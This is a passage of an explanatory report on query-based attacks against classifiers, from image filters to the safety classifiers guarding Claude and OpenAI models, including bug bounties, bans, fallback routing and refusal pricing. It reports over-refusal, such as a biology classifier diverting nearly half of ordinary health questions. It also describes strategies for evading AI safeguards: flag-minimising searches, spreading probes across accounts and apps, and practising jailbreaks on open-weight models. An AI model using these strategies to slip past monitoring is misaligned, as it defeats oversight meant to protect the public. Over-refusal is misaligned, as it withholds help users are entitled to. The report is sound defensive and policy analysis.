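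These attackers could see confidence scores, so the figures may not apply to a service that returns only labels. The figures are also five years old, and research on both attacks and defences has continued, so today's attackers may need fewer queries than those in the tests. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) presents another defence against attackers who see scores.

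### When the attacker sends the same image again

Randomness can help an attacker who doesn't try to find the boundary. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who keeps sending the same image until the classifier makes a mistake. The researchers call this the "nag factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in.

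If a randomized classifier labels an image correctly with probability *p* each time, the chance that it does so *N* times in a row is *p*^*N*. Suppose an attacker has 100 harmful images and the classifier catches each with 99% probability on every try. On the first try, about one gets through. After 100 tries with each image, about 63 have got through at least once, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. A deterministic classifier with the same average accuracy would let the same image through every time and block the other 99.

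The researchers confirmed this with a well-known defence that makes many noisy copies of an image, classifies each and takes the majority label. The defence became less reliable as the attacker made more attempts when it used fresh noise each time, but not when it reused the same noise patterns.

They then asked whether the randomness had contributed anything to begin with. For three published defences, they built versions with fixed noise and attacked both versions using full knowledge of the model:

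- The majority-vote defence was about equally robust with fixed and fresh noise once it used at least five noisy copies. The original design uses 100.
- A defence that adds noise and then cleans the image with the classifier itself performed almost identically in both versions.
- A defence that cleans the image with a separate image-generating model labelled 88% of attacked images correctly with fresh noise but only 67% with a single fixed pattern. Alternating between two fixed patterns raised this to 83%, and three patterns matched the original.

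Most of the protection therefore came from the voting and cleaning. In the third case, though, some variation clearly did help.

Lucas and colleagues also argue that randomness makes a defence harder to evaluate. If a test attack fails, the tester can't easily tell whether the classifier is robust or the noise confused that particular attack. A company might then deploy a weak defence because its tests missed the weakness. The researchers recommend that anyone who proposes a randomized defence also test a version without randomness. An operator can run that test privately and still use noise in the public service.

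These findings conflict less with those of Qin and colleagues than they first appear to. Lucas and colleagues mostly studied attackers who have a copy of the model, and they accept that randomness hampers attackers who can only send queries. But these attackers can still resend an image, and they need only one success. Noise therefore better suits a service that limits repeated attempts. Exact copies are easy to recognise, so even a simple memory of earlier images could return the original answer and remove the benefit of trying again.

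### What a flag costs

To apply their cost formula, Debenedetti and colleagues counted how many of an attack's queries the classifier flagged. On ImageNet, where they treated the image's original label as the forbidden one, existing attacks had 50% to 84% of their queries flagged. The most efficient attack needed only 328 queries, but the classifier flagged 244 of them.

The researchers then designed attacks that cut the number of flags by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3 by sending more harmless queries. One attack needed two to three times as many queries in total, but others needed 350 to 1,420 times as many, which would probably make them impractical.

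They also tested a commercial detector of indecent images on 200 pictures. To estimate how many accounts an attacker would need, they used Facebook's published rules at the time, under which seven violations led to a one-day ban on posting.

| Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing method | 225 | 172 | 25 |
| Method designed to avoid flags | 311 | 79 | 12 |

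The new method uses 38% more queries in total than the old one. If a flagged query is given 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary query, the new method's weighted total is less than half the old one's. The researchers thought a weight between 1,000 and 10,000 plausible for Facebook and Twitter, since both allowed users to post large amounts of harmless material but restricted them after a few violations. The altered images were visibly different from the originals, although they remained indecent. The commercial detector was harder to evade than the research models.

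A counting argument gives a rough idea of how strict a limit on flags has to be. If an attacker sends *n* queries and can afford at most *k* flags, the number of different sequences of answers is

C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to place *i* flags among *n* queries. To locate a threshold among 1,000 positions, the attacker needs at least 1,000 possible sequences. This takes at least 999 queries if only one flag is allowed, 45 if two are allowed and 19 if three are allowed, compared with ten if flags are unlimited. A limit on flags therefore greatly slows a search along a single scale only if the limit is very strict. Real attacks on images trigger far more flags because they have to search in many directions.

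False positives prevent most platforms from being that strict. Suppose an honest user uploads 1,000 photos to a platform whose classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless images. The user can expect one false flag. If false flags are independent, the chance of seven or more is less than one in 10,000, but the chance of three or more is about 8%. With a false positive rate of 1%, the user can expect ten false flags and will probably exceed even the limit of seven. False flags also tend to cluster, so an art teacher who uploads an album of classical nudes could reach the limit in an afternoon. A platform that counts flags therefore also needs a quick way for people to appeal.

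Neither a query memory nor a limit on flags helps when an attacker develops an adversarial example on another model and sends only the finished image. Chen and colleagues found that 59% to 74% of such images fooled an unprotected CIFAR-10 classifier when the attacker aimed for any wrong label. Training the classifier on adversarial examples reduced this to 14% to 16%, but raised the error rate on ordinary images from 7.8% to 14.6%.

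## AI model safeguards: bug bounties, account bans and monitoring across requests

AI companies train their language models to refuse dangerous requests, such as those about chemical weapons. Users still find jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards, so some companies add separate safety classifiers that check each conversation as it happens. Attackers can probe these classifiers much as they probe image filters. The best-documented of these classifiers protect Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models.

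### Checking the request and the answer

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system with two classifiers. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas (Anthropic's public summary, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). The researchers had a language model write many requests and answers for each item on the list, then trained the classifiers on them. If a new danger appears, they can change the list and generate new examples.

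After each token (a word or part of a word) that a language model writes, the output classifier scores how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. The system stops the answer as soon as one score passes a threshold, and later harmless text can't reverse the decision. The researchers therefore trained the classifier increasingly on its highest score so far, not just on its latest one.

The cut-off also depends on ordinary software working properly. In one test, a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. One participant seemed to have beaten the classifiers until the researchers found the error.

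The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial product. Anthropic tested a later, much more practical version with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts, of which 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals was not statistically significant, because it amounted to only about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

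### An extra check that the user doesn't see

The 2025 system checked requests and answers separately, so it could miss a harmful answer that looked harmless on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that evaluates the answer together with the request. The single classifier more than halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses, but cost 50% more to run.

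The researchers then reduced the compute needed by checking in two stages. The first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the model already produces internally while it writes. It takes almost no extra compute, so it can run on every conversation. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the conversation to a larger classifier. It then combines the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight, and refuses only if the combined score is high.

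The probe also averages its score over neighbouring tokens, so one alarming word in a chemistry lesson is less likely to stop the answer.

In a month-long background test on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. About 109 of every 110 exchanges sent to the second stage would therefore have continued normally. Unlike a soft decline or a login check, the second stage runs inside the system, so the first threshold stays hidden unless there is a noticeable delay.

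The table compares the versions. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost compared with the 2025 design | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (2025 design) | 100% | 19 | 0.073% |
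| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 28% | 9 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5% | 5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the model and that the refusal rate fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the researchers' rebuilt version of the 2025 design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and the drop from that rate is about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two intermediate versions.

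The final system is probably more secure than the 2025 design, but this is not certain. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. If the final system were no more secure, they would have found about 3.7 on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none.

### What the bug bounties found

Much of this evidence comes from red teaming, in which people attack a system with the operator's permission. In a bug bounty, the operator pays those who succeed. Anthropic was mainly looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a dangerous field. These are much more useful to an attacker than a jailbreak that works on a single question, because the attacker can keep getting help throughout a long project.

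For the first bounty, on the 2025 prototype, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people and estimate that 183 actively took part, spending about 4,720 hours in total. Participants had ten questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a report. For most of the programme, they could submit an attempt, learn which answers had passed, and try again. Anthropic paid $95,000 for partial successes and survey responses, but none of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. The result is weak evidence about a usable product, though, because the prototype refused 44% of ordinary traffic.

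A public test in February 2025 was more realistic. According to Anthropic, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours in one week on more than 300,000 chats with a protected model, trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded in the first five days, but four participants got answers to all eight questions in the last two. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks to be universal and another to be borderline. It paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

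An automated grader gave participants very valuable feedback by telling them whether an answer contained enough detail. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) records that participants needed at least 40 rounds of grading to pass the sixth question. Even those who had already passed seven questions spent at least three more hours on the eighth. A real attacker can see whether the classifier has blocked an answer, but not whether the answer is correct. Checking could mean carrying out the instructions, which is slow and dangerous.

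Participants also benefited because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. On a commercial service, the company could have investigated people who kept triggering them. The four winners spent an average of about 50 hours each, or roughly 4,000 chats at the test's average pace. If only a tenth of those chats had triggered a classifier, the company would have had an average of about 400 warnings about each winner.

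Anthropic and OpenAI have since made bounties a regular part of their defences. In its 2025 report, Anthropic lists rewards from $1,500 to $26,000 and calculates that a skilled person who earned the top reward with 50 hours of work would make $520 an hour. Most participants earn much less, since the public test paid an average of about $15 an hour across all participants. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak in biology to $50,000 and made its bounty an ongoing private programme.

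Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that two British government bodies, the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute, welcome bug bounties but warn that sorting through the reports can take a lot of work. They also ask how companies could cooperate on attacks that succeed against several models. Secrecy makes such cooperation harder. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* puts all prompts and findings under a non-disclosure agreement, which keeps them from criminals but could also keep them from other companies' security teams.

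The same programme requires a winning prompt to work in a new chat without triggering moderation. This tests the finished jailbreak but doesn't count the flags its author triggered while developing it. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* partly fills this gap by accepting reports of ways to evade bans or controls on automated use.

### Why judging each request alone isn't enough

The AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published in February 2026, reported that an automated search got past Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers using only a block/no-block signal, though the search needed hundreds of thousands of queries on accounts exempt from bans.

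Any classifier that visibly blocks requests gives attackers this signal, so the institute doubts that better classifiers alone will solve the problem. It recommends batch-level monitoring instead, because a curious student might send one request that gets refused but almost certainly wouldn't send thousands of very similar ones.

The exemption from bans matters a great deal because it meant that being flagged had almost no consequences. The institute notes that repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned, and it counts such bans as an example of batch-level monitoring. If a provider closed each account after ten flags, an attacker whose search caused 100,000 flags would need 10,000 accounts and would have to keep the provider from linking them.

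The finding also took unusual skill. The institute spent months on the research, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the result, even with the institute's help. The institute told both companies about the finding before publishing it, and both have developed specific countermeasures.

Batch-level monitoring can use more powerful classifiers than a check that must finish before the user gets an answer. Anthropic runs such classifiers on conversations afterwards, when they can take longer and use more computing power because nobody is waiting. An attacker also learns less from this monitoring, because a ban three days later could be due to any of several hundred requests, whereas a refusal within a second shows which request caused it.

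### Warnings, bans and patches

OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains the company's rules for businesses that build products on its models. OpenAI sorts requests into risk levels. If a business repeatedly reaches a high level, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the business loses access to the model.

The warning gives an honest business time to find the customer responsible. OpenAI also recommends that businesses attach a code to each request to identify the end user without revealing a name or email address. OpenAI can then block that person instead of the whole business. The codes are optional. OpenAI says it can't currently unblock an individual code, so a mistaken block could permanently shut an honest person out of that product.

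Since September 2026, OpenAI has also varied its safeguards by account. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), about the safeguards for its GPT-6 Astra model, describes a stricter limit on cybersecurity help for accounts that look risky. For high-risk users, OpenAI has also widened the context it monitors to catch misuse spread over several conversations. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company trained the model itself to refuse more for such users.

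Probing becomes less reliable if an attacker's flagged requests make the system stricter, because earlier answers no longer show where the limit is. An honest user whom OpenAI wrongly flags also gets more refusals, and may not know why the same question works for a colleague.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) states that the company banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. It received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, about 3% of those appealed. The ban total covers every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service, so it doesn't show how many people were probing the classifiers. Fewer than 4% of bans led to an appeal, which could mean that most were justified, but some honest users may have switched to another company instead of appealing.

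Fast patching limits how long a jailbreak stays useful. Anthropic's 2025 report describes an experiment with about 16,000 prompts from the first bounty. The researchers took the earlier half, had a language model write variations on the jailbreaks, and trained a new classifier on the results. The attack success rate on the later half dropped from 11% to 0.53%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and testing one to two hours, although deploying a new classifier can take days.

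The new classifier also produced more false positives, which rose from 17.9% to 21.5% on a set of graduate-level biology questions. Something similar happened in June 2026, after researchers at Amazon reported a way round the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company worked on the problem with the US government and others for about two weeks, and that its new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That classifier also raised more false alarms during routine coding and debugging.

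In 2025, Anthropic expected a highly effective public jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or 36 to 73 days a year. The company argues that such gaps are tolerable because an amateur trying to make a weapon would need help over weeks or months. It is less confident about cases where a short conversation would be enough and even one day could matter.

### Many accounts and missing records

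Bans work best when banned users can't easily come back. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says the company may close a user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. But when someone uses a model through another company's app, OpenAI may know only which app sent the request. OpenAI asks businesses to keep blocked users from opening new accounts and depends on them to do it.

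An attacker may send five suspicious requests through each of 200 small apps, much as card details can be guessed across many shops. Each app would receive only five, and only the model provider could add up all 1,000. If the provider couldn't reliably tell that the users were the same person, it would have to compare the requests themselves, as the query-memory defences for images do. Such a comparison could also flag thousands of students who paste in the same exam question.

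Comparing requests over time requires some record of them, which privacy requirements can prevent. A hospital or law firm may insist on a zero-retention agreement, under which the provider doesn't store its requests. A classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but nobody can later search the text for a pattern. The provider could keep only a count of flags for each user, if the agreement allows it. The count would reveal a user who triggers the classifier 50 times, but not one who splits a harmful project into 50 harmless-looking questions.

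Anthropic's safety policy lists log retention among the controls that could justify giving a trusted customer a less restricted model. The policy also requires equivalent safeguards when another company hosts the model, but Anthropic's explanation of how it meets this requirement is confidential.

### Honest users who look like attackers

Security professionals are often hired to break into their clients' systems, so their requests can be identical to a criminal's. Anthropic acknowledges this in its July 2026 description of Fable 5's safeguards, and says the requests differ in who is doing the work and who authorized it, neither of which a classifier can reliably judge from the text. Fable 5 therefore blocks such work for everyone until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it trusts. It also blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin.

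Limits on the number of flags are hard to set for the same reason. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, an ordinary user who sends 1,000 requests can expect 0.5 false flags on average, and if the flags are independent, the chance of five or more is about one in 6,000. At the 21.5% rate in Anthropic's patching experiment, a biologist whose questions resemble the graduate-level set could expect about 11 false flags from 50 questions. A limit of ten flags would hardly affect most customers but could get the biologist banned within a day.

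OpenAI also warns that its checks on GPT-6 Astra may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running AI agent tasks and tasks with no obvious link to cybersecurity.

Both companies offer less restricted access to some professionals. Anthropic checks by hand whether each applicant's organization is legitimate and how well it protects its systems, which favors established laboratories over independent researchers. Exempt accounts are also worth stealing, so Anthropic monitors how customers use them and pays outside firms to look for leaked access keys. The institute's own research shows why some exemptions are necessary. A provider that bans everyone who tests its classifiers loses researchers' reports and can learn about weaknesses only by detecting people who exploit them.

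### Practice on open-weight models

Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can run those models on their own computers. An attacker who develops a jailbreak on one of these models triggers no flags at Anthropic or OpenAI and needs no account that a provider could close. If the jailbreak also works on a commercial model, the company may see only a few requests, which leaves batch-level monitoring little to detect. The same is true of altered images prepared on another model.

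This kind of practice has limits because many jailbreaks target the model's own training to refuse, and one that succeeds there may still be blocked by a separate, secret classifier. The probe in Anthropic's 2026 system is especially hard to copy because it relies on internal numbers that outsiders can't see. An attacker still has to try the jailbreak on the real service, where a refusal counts as a flag.

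An attacker may not need the commercial model. When Anthropic investigated the Amazon report, it found that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5. Blocking this work on Fable 5 inconvenienced honest programmers and did little to hinder criminals. Strict limits make more sense for abilities that freely available models lack, and those abilities change whenever someone releases a better free model.

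### Rating a jailbreak by the effort it takes

The Amazon report had large consequences. The US government placed export controls on Fable 5 in June 2026, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users for more than two weeks. Yet Anthropic considered the bypass minor. The company then proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks in cybersecurity, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale runs from CJS-0, for information only, to CJS-4, critical, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. It combines scores on four questions:

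- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond tools that are already available?
- On how many different tasks or targets does it work?
- How much human effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker find or obtain it?

If the answer to the first question is "not at all", the rating is CJS-0 whatever the other answers are. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before then would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak would rate CJS-0, because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

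Once attackers use automation, the third question is the hardest to answer. Anthropic's first outline gives a low score to a jailbreak that needs skilled prompting and many retries, and a high score to one that works on the first or second try. This makes sense if a person does the retrying. Suppose a jailbreak works 1% of the time, so it takes 100 tries on average. At two minutes a try, a person would need more than three hours. A program could do the same work unattended, so the jailbreak would score low if judged by retries but high if judged by human effort. The fuller July draft emphasizes human effort and skill, which is a better measure than the number of retries.

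Human effort can also be a misleading measure of a safeguard's strength. Cunningham and colleagues report that in 569,000 queries, no bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system without a probe. Experts outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. Counting only the hours of people working mostly by hand would have made the system look safer than it was. Defenders can also automate attacks, and OpenAI uses its own automated attackers to look for weaknesses before it releases a model.

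The need to retry still protects a system if each failure has consequences for the attacker. In the example above, a jailbreak that works 1% of the time fails 99 times on average before it succeeds. If every failure causes a flag and five flags close an account, the attacker needs about 20 accounts. On a service that never counts flags, the same 99 failures have almost no consequences. The number of flags is therefore a better measure of the danger than the number of hours, but using it makes the rating depend on the service. The two British agencies raise the related question of how to judge severity without knowing where a model will be used.

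The fourth question has a similar weakness. A jailbreak that takes months of specialist work to find scores zero for discoverability. But if the specialists spend those months building a search program, the next jailbreak may take them only a few days. Patching the first one would then achieve little, and rating jailbreaks one at a time could give each a modest score without measuring the danger of the program that produces them.

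Assessors can correct for this under the draft because the calculated score is a minimum that they can raise, for example when a jailbreak will take a long time to fix. They could also measure effort against the tools available on the day of the assessment, as the draft already does for capability. A jailbreak that rated low because it needed a week of skilled work would then rate higher once a program could do that work overnight.

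## Claude's switch to a weaker model and OpenAI's partial answers

AI companies have alternatives to refusing requests that their safety classifiers flag. Anthropic usually passes the request to a less capable version of Claude, which answers if its own safeguards allow it. OpenAI trains its models to give the harmless part of an answer and leave out the rest. Both approaches give honest users some help, but they can show an attacker that a request was sensitive.

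### How a flagged request reaches another model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with this kind of fallback on 9 June 2026. In its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company argues that users are far better off with an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, then its next most capable model, than with a refusal. Opus 4.8 is less skilled at hacking and biology, so it can safely answer some questions that would be risky for Fable 5 to answer.

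Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes what happens in the company's apps:

1. Classifiers check the user's request and everything else the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations. Text that the user didn't write can therefore trigger a classifier.
2. If a classifier fires, the app runs the same request on a less capable model.
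3. The user sees a notice about the switch, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it.
4. The conversation stays with the less capable model until the user switches back.

Users can turn off automatic switching. If they do, a flag pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message or send it to the weaker model.

Developers who build products on Claude receive only a refusal unless they turn the fallback on. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, for about an hour after a fallback, the system usually sends later messages in the conversation straight to the model that answered. This saves the developer from paying for repeated refusals, but it also sends harmless follow-up questions to the weaker model.

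Anthropic blocks some requests outright. The table shows what happens with Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

| Subject of the flagged request | What happens | Does Anthropic charge for a refusal before any output? |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 takes over | No |
| Biology with possible harmful uses, such as virology | Opus 5 takes over | Yes |
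| Development of advanced language models | Opus 5 takes over | Yes |
| Extraction of Claude's internal reasoning | Blocked outright | Yes |

The last row describes a defence against distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on Claude's output. At launch, Fable 5 passed suspected distillation requests to Opus 4.8. A further category covers other violations of Anthropic's usage policy, and refusals there are free if they come before any output.

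### What Anthropic discloses and withholds

When a request triggers a classifier, the developer normally learns which policy area it fell under and, if another model took over, which model answered. Anthropic also supplies a short explanation and a record of each attempt. Some refusals don't fit a named policy area, so the developer receives no category.

Anthropic doesn't publish the full routing table, which determines the recommended fallback for each model and policy area. Its help pages list the fallbacks only for the main policy areas. The documented response doesn't include a classifier score.

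Developers need the information Anthropic discloses about refusals and model switches. A refusal arrives as a successful response, so software that checks only for errors will miss it. Suppose a hospital uses Fable 5 to explain test results to patients. If a classifier blocks a request and the hospital's software doesn't check for refusals, the patient may see an empty page. If Opus 4.8 answers instead, the hospital needs to know, because it may have tested only Fable 5 for accuracy.

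The policy area also helps the developer decide what to do next. Another model can often take over after a cybersecurity refusal, but a refusal for trying to extract Claude's reasoning calls for a change to the product. Harmless software often triggers this classifier by asking Claude to write out its private notes before answering, and Anthropic recommends asking for a short explanation instead. Anthropic also advises developers to count refusals and fallback answers separately, so that they notice if users are getting neither model's help.

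### From free refusals to paid ones

When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic did not charge for refusals that came before any output. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explained that this rule applied to all the company's commercial models. By September, Anthropic was charging for such refusals in three areas: biology, language-model development and the extraction of Claude's reasoning. It says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. If a classifier stops an answer partway through, the customer pays for the input and the text already produced, whatever the subject.

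Free refusals had made a blocked request cheaper than an allowed one, so the extra price of a flagged query was negative in the cost formula of Debenedetti and colleagues. Charging for the input removes this discount but doesn't add a penalty.

Anthropic's documentation gives an example of a refusal with 412 input tokens. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, that refusal would cost about 0.4 cents, and 100,000 of them would cost $412. Rate limits and account bans are therefore likely to deter a well-funded attacker more than the charge does. All refusals, even free ones, count against the customer's rate limit.

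The charge depends on the length of the request, not on how suspicious it looks. At the same price per token, a researcher who attaches a 100,000-token document would pay about $1 for a refusal, more than 240 times the cost of the short example. This is before any discount for text that Anthropic has already stored for reuse.

Anthropic says it charges in these three areas because it measures few false positives there. It doesn't charge for early refusals in cybersecurity, where it tells users to expect high fallback rates. Customers therefore avoid the charge where the classifiers make the most mistakes, but those wrongly flagged in the three areas still pay. If a second model answers, the customer pays for that answer too. For most models, Anthropic credits the extra cost of loading the conversation into the second model.

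Whether a refusal counts as a mistake also depends on how the company defines a mistake. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines a false positive as a flagged request outside the subjects that the classifier is supposed to catch. Those subjects include virology with both medical and harmful uses, so Anthropic can count a refusal as correct even when a vaccine laboratory asked a legitimate question.

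Anthropic says on its help pages that it charges for some refusals in order to disrupt coordinated attacks, but honest users who follow its advice on retrying may also be charged. Someone who returns to the stronger model after a switch may trigger the classifier again because the original message is still in the conversation. Anthropic advises that "Editing your previous message before retrying often helps." An honest person who rewrites a biology question three times could pay for three refusals, and a single rewrite may look much like an attacker's next attempt.

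The difference becomes clearer over time, since an honest user normally stops after a few tries. Anthropic says it considers "account trust signals", but it doesn't specify them on the help page or explain there whether repeated edits count against a user. Its advice to developers is safer, which is to send a refused request to another model because the same one will usually refuse again. A person who accepts the weaker model's answer also avoids further flags.

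Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and similarly capable models for 30 days, partly to support batch-level monitoring. It acknowledges that the policy hurts its business with customers.

### The safety margin and the June 2026 suspension

Fable 5 blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and this safety margin is meant to limit what a jailbreak can reach. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 and gives harmful ones at least 80. A jailbreak that lowers scores by 25 points could bring a harmful request from 85 down to 60. That request would get past a threshold of 75 but not a threshold of 50, though the lower threshold would also block every harmless request that scores between 50 and 75.

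Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch. The company expected most successful jailbreaks to reach only material in the margin or just beyond it, and the most dangerous help to stay blocked.

Before the launch, a bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, and one outside tester found that Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-message cybersecurity requests it was sent. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing.

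A bypass that Amazon researchers reported soon afterwards tested the margin. Fable 5 identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws. Anthropic found that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. The company concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work and none of Fable 5's exceptional abilities.

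By then, the US government had already prohibited foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for selected partners. The order came on 12 June, three days after the launch. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality right away, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. The company argued that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop essentially all new releases of leading models. The government allowed some US organizations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

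If Anthropic's assessment is right, the margin worked as intended. But the model had still done something its classifiers were supposed to block, and outsiders who didn't know where the margin ended couldn't easily tell whether the bypass had exposed anything dangerous. A company with a wide margin may therefore have to explain more breaches that cause no harm.

Anthropic has an interest in describing the incident as minor, but it says researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new versions of the safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

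The classifier that Anthropic trained to block the technique caused extra false alarms and probably added little security, because weaker models could already do the same work. Its main benefit may have been helping to get the model back into service.

### What the margin cost people with health questions

Fable 5's biology classifier was even broader at launch and blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic says developing a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Many medicines are linked to dangerous research, which makes it difficult to tell harmless questions from dangerous ones. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic components of snake venom.

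In *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) measured how this affected ordinary questions. They took the first 500 questions, in alphabetical order, from HealthSearchQA, a public collection of 3,173 health questions that people ask online. Between 9 and 12 June, they entered each question once in a new conversation with Fable 5. Two reviewers independently recorded whether Claude switched models before answering. They agreed in 94.8% of cases, and a third reviewer settled the rest.

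Fable 5 passed 243 of the 500 questions (48.6%) to Opus 4.8. It fully answered 236 itself, and its safeguards cut off the other 21 answers partway through. The researchers were more concerned about these interrupted answers, because a reader may see a medical claim without the qualification that would have followed.

The rate varied widely between subjects:

| Subject | Questions passed to Opus 4.8 |
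|---|---|
| Cancer | 32 of 36 (89%) |
| Pregnancy and reproductive health | 23 of 29 (79%) |
| Infectious disease | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| Mental and behavioural health | 5 of 19 (26%) |

Some of these groups are small, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The type of question also mattered. Claude switched to the weaker model for 63% of questions about how serious a condition was or how it would develop, but for only one of the 55 questions about diagnosis or treatment. It switched for "Can you survive ovarian cancer?" and for a question about whether low blood pressure can cause blue lips, but Fable 5 answered the same question about high blood pressure.

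The researchers didn't record what Opus 4.8 replied, so the study doesn't show that half of these people would have gone without an answer. They also asked each question only once, and nobody independently checked that every question was harmless. The alphabetical sample seems to have made little difference, since the rate was between 47.5% and 48.8% when the researchers adjusted for the mix of questions in the full collection.

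Anthropic reported at launch that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. Both figures can be right, because an overall average can hide a very high rate for people with one kind of question. If 5% of sessions consisted of a single health question and Claude switched models in half of them, those sessions would add only about 2.5 percentage points to the overall rate.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was given the same questions and declined 95 of them. Only 25 of those were among the 243 that Fable 5 passed to a weaker model. The two systems respond differently to a flag, so the totals aren't directly comparable, but the small overlap suggests that they flagged quite different questions.

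The developer Osmani described similar problems outside medicine. Fable 5 handed over to a weaker model when asked "What is a cell?", when asked for help with nicotine withdrawal, and when asked about a favourite lobe-finned fish. These are individual examples, but they show how broad the classifier was.

### The August update

In August, Anthropic introduced a new biology classifier that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The company rewrote the classifier's list of permitted and forbidden content to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier.

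Users should now see far fewer switches when they ask about symptoms, lab results or school biology. Anthropic doesn't recommend Fable 5 for professional drug development because it still passes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model.

If the 85% reduction applied equally to the 500 health questions, Fable 5 would pass on about 36 of them instead of 243. The actual number could be quite different, because Anthropic measured the reduction across its own products.

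A company can reduce false positives either by teaching the classifier to distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones more accurately, or by raising the threshold and accepting a smaller margin. Anthropic's announcement describes a more accurate classifier and a boundary that blocks fewer harmless requests. The company says it checked that the new version still generally catches harmful requests, but it gives no figure for how many the classifier misses, so outsiders can't tell how much protection the company gave up, if any.

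The update came before the September charge for biology refusals. If Anthropic had charged for them in June, it would have billed many people for ordinary health questions.

### Verification for professionals

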